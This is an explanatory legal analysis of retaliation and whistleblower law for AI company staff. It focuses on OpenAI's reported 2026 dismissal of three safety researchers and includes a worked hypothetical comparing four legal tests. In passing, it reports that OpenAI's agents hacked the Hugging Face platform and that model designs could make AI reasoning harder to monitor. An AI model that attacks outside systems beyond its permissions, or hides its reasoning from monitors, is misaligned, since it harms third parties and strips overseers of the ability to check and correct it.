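No AI developer is known to have fired somebody for working to rule. The reported dismissals followed safety warnings, objections to a product or contact with outsiders, and each time the company denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. An employee who has done something the law protects must therefore also prove that this action helped cause the dismissal. The amount of proof required varies between laws and can decide who wins.

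### The three OpenAI researchers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to hack the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

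OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October it described a significant breach of trust and said that it does not fire employees for raising concerns (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026). OpenAI has not publicly identified the information or the rules involved. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

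Each of the three says the company gave a different explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article critical of OpenAI, reports that Balesni says he heard he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email.

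Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They denied being the source of a news article about model designs that would make an AI system's reasoning harder to monitor, and said the article had damaged their efforts to get several companies to limit such designs. They believed that speaking to outsiders had been within the scope of their jobs, and pointed out that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni said he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

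Wang's account is the most specific. She says an executive had given her access to the emails for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. The executive's messages kept arriving in the same inbox as her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed or disputed these details.

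Later reports focused on private messages. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly fired the three after checking their personal phones. It found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

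The disappearing messages prove little, because people use them for ordinary privacy as well as to hide leaks, and the messages that would show the reason are gone. Nolan reports that OpenAI itself had given METR and Redwood six days of access after the hack, so some contact with these organisations was plainly allowed. The dispute is therefore likely to depend on what the three shared and when.

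On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about what they called the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November for answers.

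As of early December 2026, there is no known public reply to the lawmakers and no known NLRB charge or lawsuit by the researchers. It is too early to conclude much from this, because the researchers have until about the end of March 2027 to file a charge with the NLRB, and claims under California's section 1102.5 generally have a three-year limit.

None of the three is known to have slowed work or refused an order. Korbak and Balesni made disclosures that OpenAI calls improper and they call a normal part of the job. Even if Korbak proved that OpenAI fired him over METR, that would not be enough for him to win, because the law rarely protects disclosures to private organisations. He would have a stronger case if he could identify a breach of law that he had reported inside the company. OpenAI praised the researchers for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas", which suggests that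 they had objected internally, but neither side has described a particular objection. The three published the open letter a week after the dismissals, so it cannot have caused them.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR. That has not happened. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations that would place assessors inside the company.

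### Earlier objections and warnings at OpenAI

Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The product was an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. She is not known to have refused an order or delayed the launch. Her objection would count as a protected report in California only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the launch would break a law, and the public accounts do not show whether she named one.

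Two other OpenAI employees reportedly told executives, months before the Hugging Face hack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. The House Democrats described this exchange in their letter, citing *The New York Times*, and complained that OpenAI had left it out of an earlier reply to Casar. According to Constantin, OpenAI said on the day of the letter that its new monitoring systems had flagged the hack more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the events, which seems to support the two employees' concern.

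There is no report that OpenAI fired or punished them. They objected, but nothing suggests that they stopped or slowed the tests. If they had refused to continue without monitoring, the executives' reply could have become important evidence, much like the BNSF supervisor's radio remark about the brake test. The reply shows that managers knew of the concern and wanted speed, although a general wish for speed is not an order to break a rule.

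OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 involved a similar disagreement about what counts as confidential. He had written a memo warning that the company was not protecting its models and research secrets well enough against espionage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he shared it with the board after a major security incident and received a formal warning from human resources. OpenAI later fired him for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a safety planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything he thought sensitive. The company said his warning about security had not led to his dismissal. Because he had both objected internally and shared a document externally, a court would have had to determine what part each played in the dismissal.

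### When an employer has two reasons

Employers seldom write down that they fired someone for a protected act, and they often have another reason that is at least partly true. A stated reason that hides the real one is called a pretext. An employer can also have two real reasons, as BNSF did when it fired Curtis Rookaird partly for the time a brake test had taken and partly for his conduct at the end of the shift.

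Most retaliation laws address the reason for a dismissal in two steps. The employee first proves that the protected act played a part in the dismissal. The employer can then avoid liability, or at least damages, by proving that it would have fired the employee anyway. The laws differ on how large a part the protected act must have played and on how strong the employer's proof must be.

Under the NLRA, the two steps come from *Wright Line* (1980), in which a company fired an inspector who supported a union, citing discrepancies in his time records. The NLRB's General Counsel must first show that the employee engaged in concerted activity, that the employer knew about it, and that hostility towards it was a motivating factor in the dismissal. The employer must then prove that it would more likely than not have dismissed the employee even without that activity. It cannot do this if its stated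 reason is false or if it did not rely on that reason at the time. The inspector won, partly because the company had not handled the discrepancies in its usual way.

The US Supreme Court approved this test in *NLRB v. Transportation Management* (1983). A company had fired Sam Santillo, a bus driver who was trying to organise a union, for leaving his keys in the bus and taking unauthorised breaks. Other drivers commonly did both without being punished. The Court thought it fair for the employer to lose if nobody could separate its lawful and unlawful motives, because the employer had created that problem by acting on an unlawful motive.

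The contributing-factor test is easier for employees. It applies under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the federal contractor law and the nuclear, railway and aviation laws. The employee must prove only that the protected act helped to cause the dismissal. The employer must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired the employee anyway. Courts often take that phrase to mean highly probable, which is well above more likely than not.

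In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the employee does not have to prove that the employer acted out of hostility. It gave the example of an employer that moves a whistleblower because it thinks he would be happier in a job without reporting duties to the SEC. That employer has still treated him differently because of his report. But when the appeals court ordered a new trial in 2025, it held that the report must actually have contributed to the employer's decision. It objected that the trial judge had told jurors it was enough if Murray's report "tended to affect" the decision.

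California's Labor Code section 1102.6 sets almost the same test for claims under section 1102.5, including those by employees who refused to break the law. Some courts did not apply it consistently until *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson sold PPG's paint through a chain of hardware stores. He said his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to the wrong shade, so that the store would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. He refused and reported the scheme twice to the company's ethics hotline. PPG later fired him, citing poor sales and low ratings.

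A federal trial judge ruled against Lawson because he could not show that PPG's reason was a pretext. The appeals court asked the California Supreme Court to clarify state law, and the Supreme Court held that Lawson needed to show only that his whistleblowing had contributed to the dismissal, even if his sales really were poor. PPG would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired him for poor sales alone. SB 53 sets the same standard for claims under its whistleblower clauses.

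Under section 1102.6, the executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January would not have to show that the discrimination complaint was invented. If her objections were protected and contributed to the decision, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired her over the complaint alone. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation. That may be true of anyone outside the company, and of anyone who has to show that the complaint was invented.

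An employee who relies on the court-made public-policy exception has a harder task. In California, the employee must prove that the protected act was a substantial motivating reason for the dismissal. The word "substantial" comes from *Harris v. City of Santa Monica* (2013), a discrimination case about a bus driver fired after she said she was pregnant. The city blamed her accidents and lateness. The California Supreme Court required a substantial reason so that employers would not be liable for passing thoughts or stray remarks that made no real difference. If the employer proves that it would more likely than not have made the same decision anyway, the employee gets no damages.

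A public-policy claim can also fail before trial. Judges often decide whether a case should go to a jury by using a three-step approach from a 1973 discrimination case, *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*. The employee presents an outline of a case, the employer offers a lawful reason with some evidence for it, and the employee must then produce evidence that this reason is a pretext. Lawson had lost in the trial court under this approach. The last step is difficult for an employee whose employer had both a lawful and an unlawful reason, because the lawful one was real. Other states set different standards, and the sole-cause rule in Texas is stricter still.

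### One dismissal under four tests

Suppose an evaluator at a publicly traded AI developer in San Francisco emails her manager on behalf of four colleagues. She writes that the team cannot finish the release tests in the four days allowed. She adds that the company is about to falsely tell the public and its investors that it ran every test its safety framework requires. The email is both a group complaint about working conditions and a report of possible shareholder fraud and a possible breach of SB 53.

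Two weeks later the company fires her. It says that a month earlier she had sent a confidential test file to her personal email account, which is true. A colleague who did the same thing the year before received only a written warning, but his file was less sensitive. In a message approving the dismissal, a director complains about both the file and her email.

Suppose whoever decides the case finds that the director resented her email and that the email was a substantial reason for her dismissal. They also find a roughly 60% chance that the company would have fired her over the file alone.

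| Test | What the evaluator must prove about her email | How sure the company's proof must be | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wright Line* (NLRA) | Hostility to it was a motivating factor | More likely than not | The company wins |
| Contributing factor (Sarbanes-Oxley) | It contributed to the dismissal | Clear and convincing | The evaluator wins |
| Section 1102.6 (California) | It contributed to the dismissal | Clear and convincing | The evaluator wins |
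| Public-policy exception (California) | It was a substantial motivating reason | More likely than not | No damages |

A 60% chance that the employer would have made the same decision meets the "more likely than not" standard, but not the "clear and convincing" one. The evaluator therefore wins under two tests and gets no compensation under the other two, although nobody disputes the facts.

The four results would agree if the facts were different. If the company had fired everyone who sent sensitive files to a personal account, it would probably win under all of them. It would also win if the people who decided to fire her knew nothing about her email and nobody who did know had influenced them. If it found the file only after firing her, it could not claim that the file was the reason, although finding it might reduce what she recovers.

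The importance of her email to the decision affects the tests differently. If the director hesitated to fire her over the file and went ahead because of the email, the email contributed to the dismissal, and she could argue that it was also a substantial reason. If the director mentioned it only in passing, a jury could find that it contributed a little but was not a substantial reason. She would then fail at the first step of the public-policy claim but might still win under section 1102.6.

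She can bring several of these claims together, so she does not have to predict which test will favour her. She would probably lead with the section 1102.5 claim, because it has the easier standard and can go straight to court, unlike the Sarbanes-Oxley and *Wright Line* claims.

### Timing and earlier reviews

Timing is often the first evidence an employee has. A dismissal two weeks after a report looks suspicious, but one two years later usually does not. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the US Supreme Court said that a gap of 20 months suggested no connection at all. It also held that an employer does not show a retaliatory motive by going ahead, after a complaint, with something it was already planning.

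That second point matters in the executive's case. OpenAI fired her within weeks of her objections, but the accounts do not show when the male colleague complained or when the company began investigating. The timing would help her much less if the investigation started before she objected to the product, and more if OpenAI had known about his allegation for months and acted only after she objected.

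Since 2024, California's Labor Code has presumed retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of certain protected conduct, including reports and refusals under section 1102.5. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of another reason, so it helps employees most when the employer has little documentation.

Performance reviews from before the complaint can support either side. If an employer praised an evaluator's thorough work in March, received a complaint from the evaluator in May, and called the work obsessive in June, it needs to explain what changed. Reviews that criticised missed deadlines long before the complaint support the employer. OpenAI has praised the three researchers' contributions, so it could hardly argue now that it fired them for poor work. But good reviews are weak evidence against an accusation of mishandling information, because an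 excellent researcher can still break a confidentiality rule.

Employers also weaken their position by changing their explanation. If a manager cites poor performance at the dismissal meeting and a company lawyer later cites a security breach, a jury may conclude that neither was the real reason. OpenAI's public explanation has stayed broadly the same, but it is vague. The researchers say the company gave them more specific reasons, which differed from person to person. Those reasons may still be consistent, since three people can break the same policy in different ways. It would look worse for OpenAI if its records from before the dismissals did not match what it told each of them. Korbak's complaint that he got nothing in writing matters because a written explanation would have been harder for the company to change later.

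### Uneven enforcement of confidentiality rules

Enforcing a confidentiality rule only against people who raise concerns is strong evidence of retaliation. Santillo won because other drivers had left their keys in the bus and kept their jobs. An evaluator accused of misusing confidential files would look for colleagues who had done the same, then compare how sensitive their files were, who their managers were and what punishment they received.

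The OpenAI researchers appear to be making this kind of argument. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct that was normal a month earlier is now grounds for dismissal, nobody at the company knows what is allowed. In a lawsuit, they would need examples, such as colleagues still at the company who used disappearing messages with outside researchers or spoke to METR as freely as Korbak did. Wang could ask what happened to other employees who opened a message by mistake and reported it.

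OpenAI could reasonably answer that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, so few employees had access to similar information and there may be nobody to compare the three with. It could also answer that a company may start to enforce its rules more strictly after a serious security incident. The second answer is more convincing if the company warned staff about the change. People will have reason to be suspicious if it tightened a rule without telling anyone and then applied it first to its critics.

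### What the employer honestly believed

An employer can often defend a dismissal by showing that it honestly believed the employee had broken a rule, even if it was mistaken, because the issue is why the employer acted. A careful investigation helps to show that the belief was sincere, especially if the investigators asked the employee for an explanation. The three researchers say that rumours about a board-level memo were circulating and that nobody at OpenAI asked them about it. That failure to ask would be a weakness in the investigation only if the memo was part of the company's reasons, and not just gossip.

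Under the NLRA, an employer's sincere belief that an employee committed misconduct is not always a defence. In *NLRB v. Burnup & Sims* (1964), a company fired two employees because it believed a colleague's false report that they had threatened to use dynamite if a union campaign failed. The Supreme Court held that the dismissals were unlawful because the alleged misconduct arose during protected activity and had never happened. If a developer fired evaluators in the sincere but mistaken belief that they had leaked test data while organising a joint complaint about their workload, its sincerity would not be a defence under this rule.

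An employee may also have trouble seeing the investigation file. AIWI criticises OpenAI's policy on raising concerns because it does not rule out withholding the company's investigations from a court as confidential communications with its lawyers. California courts have held that an employer cannot rely on the quality of an investigation as its defence while keeping the investigation secret, but it can still withhold the file if it uses a different defence.

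### Messages about delay

Employees' own messages are likely to be the most damaging evidence in a working-to-rule case. The evaluators in Case B agree to use the full ten days to delay a release. If one of them writes to the others that the tests will be done on day four but nobody should submit the results until day ten, the company has written evidence of a lawful reason for dismissal. That message could be the clear and convincing proof the company needs even under the contributing-factor test.

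By contrast, a message that gives a technical reason, such as "The last result didn't hold up, so we need three more runs," supports the evaluators' explanation, particularly if they sent it before any dispute began and the test records confirm it. Conversations will often contain both kinds of message. Employees who think that a model is dangerous may well want more runs and also be glad of the delay, and a judge would have to decide which motive explained the extra days.

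Managers' messages matter just as much. The executives' reported reply that tests had to move fast would help an employee prove that the company knew about a safety concern and valued speed more. But it would not prove why the company later fired someone. For that, the employee would want a message linking the firing to the safety concern, such as a manager asking how to get rid of the person who keeps delaying releases with safety memos.

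Even if the evaluators use disappearing messages, their colleagues can still testify about what they agreed, and any of them may have kept screenshots. Once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, both sides have a duty to keep relevant evidence. In federal court, if evaluators, or managers discussing a dismissal on Signal, let messages disappear in order to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the contents were unfavourable to them.

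### The developers' own policies on raising concerns

According to AIWI, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy by January 2026. OpenAI put it online in October 2024, saying it had long had such a policy, and expanded it in January 2026. The policy describes how employees can raise concerns, prohibits retaliation and confirms that they may report to government agencies such as the SEC. Since 2024 employees have also had a 24-hour anonymous hotline. AIWI criticises the policy for not clearly separating the people who handle complaints from executives, company lawyers and human resources. An employee who complains about an executive might reasonably worry about who will read the complaint.

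Anthropic had described parts of its policy by January and promised to publish the rest. It also promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to retaliate. Google's company-wide code of conduct forbids retaliation against people who report possible violations, but it is not specific to AI.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to support open criticism, set up anonymous reporting and not punish employees who share confidential information about risks. OpenAI pointed to its hotline in reply. The hotline partly met the request for anonymous reporting, but the disputes since then have mostly been about punishment for sharing confidential information. A policy that protects employees who call the hotline does not necessarily protect those who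 talk to an outside group such as Redwood Research.

The companies are the first to enforce these policies, so the policies offer little protection to an employee whose own managers have decided to fire them. A dismissed employee may be able to sue for breach of contract, but a signed at-will agreement makes that difficult unless the promise is specific. If the employee's report falls within a whistleblower statute, the statute applies regardless of what the policy promises. If Altman made the promise to Congress that House Democrats requested, it would put political pressure on OpenAI but would not give a dismissed researcher a right to sue.

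SB 53 may offer another way to enforce promises in a published safety framework. A large developer must comply with its framework, so if the framework promises not to retaliate against people who report breaches, firing someone for reporting one might itself violate the Act. Nobody is known to have tested this argument. The developer could reply that the duty covers how it manages catastrophic risks, not how it treats its staff. The employee could answer that managing those risks depends on people being willing to report them. Even if the argument succeeded, only California's Attorney General could seek the penalty, and the employee would still need a separate claim to get the job back.

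A company's policies can also serve as evidence. A jury may doubt the company's explanation for firing someone who raised a concern if it had promised to investigate every concern but ignored that one, or if it skipped its usual disciplinary steps. The evaluator in Case A, who refuses to sign an incomplete report, could use such a policy as evidence after first raising the missing tests through the official channel. Policies would help the five in Case B less, because OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to punish people for reporting problems, but neither is known to promise anything to employees who deliberately work more slowly.
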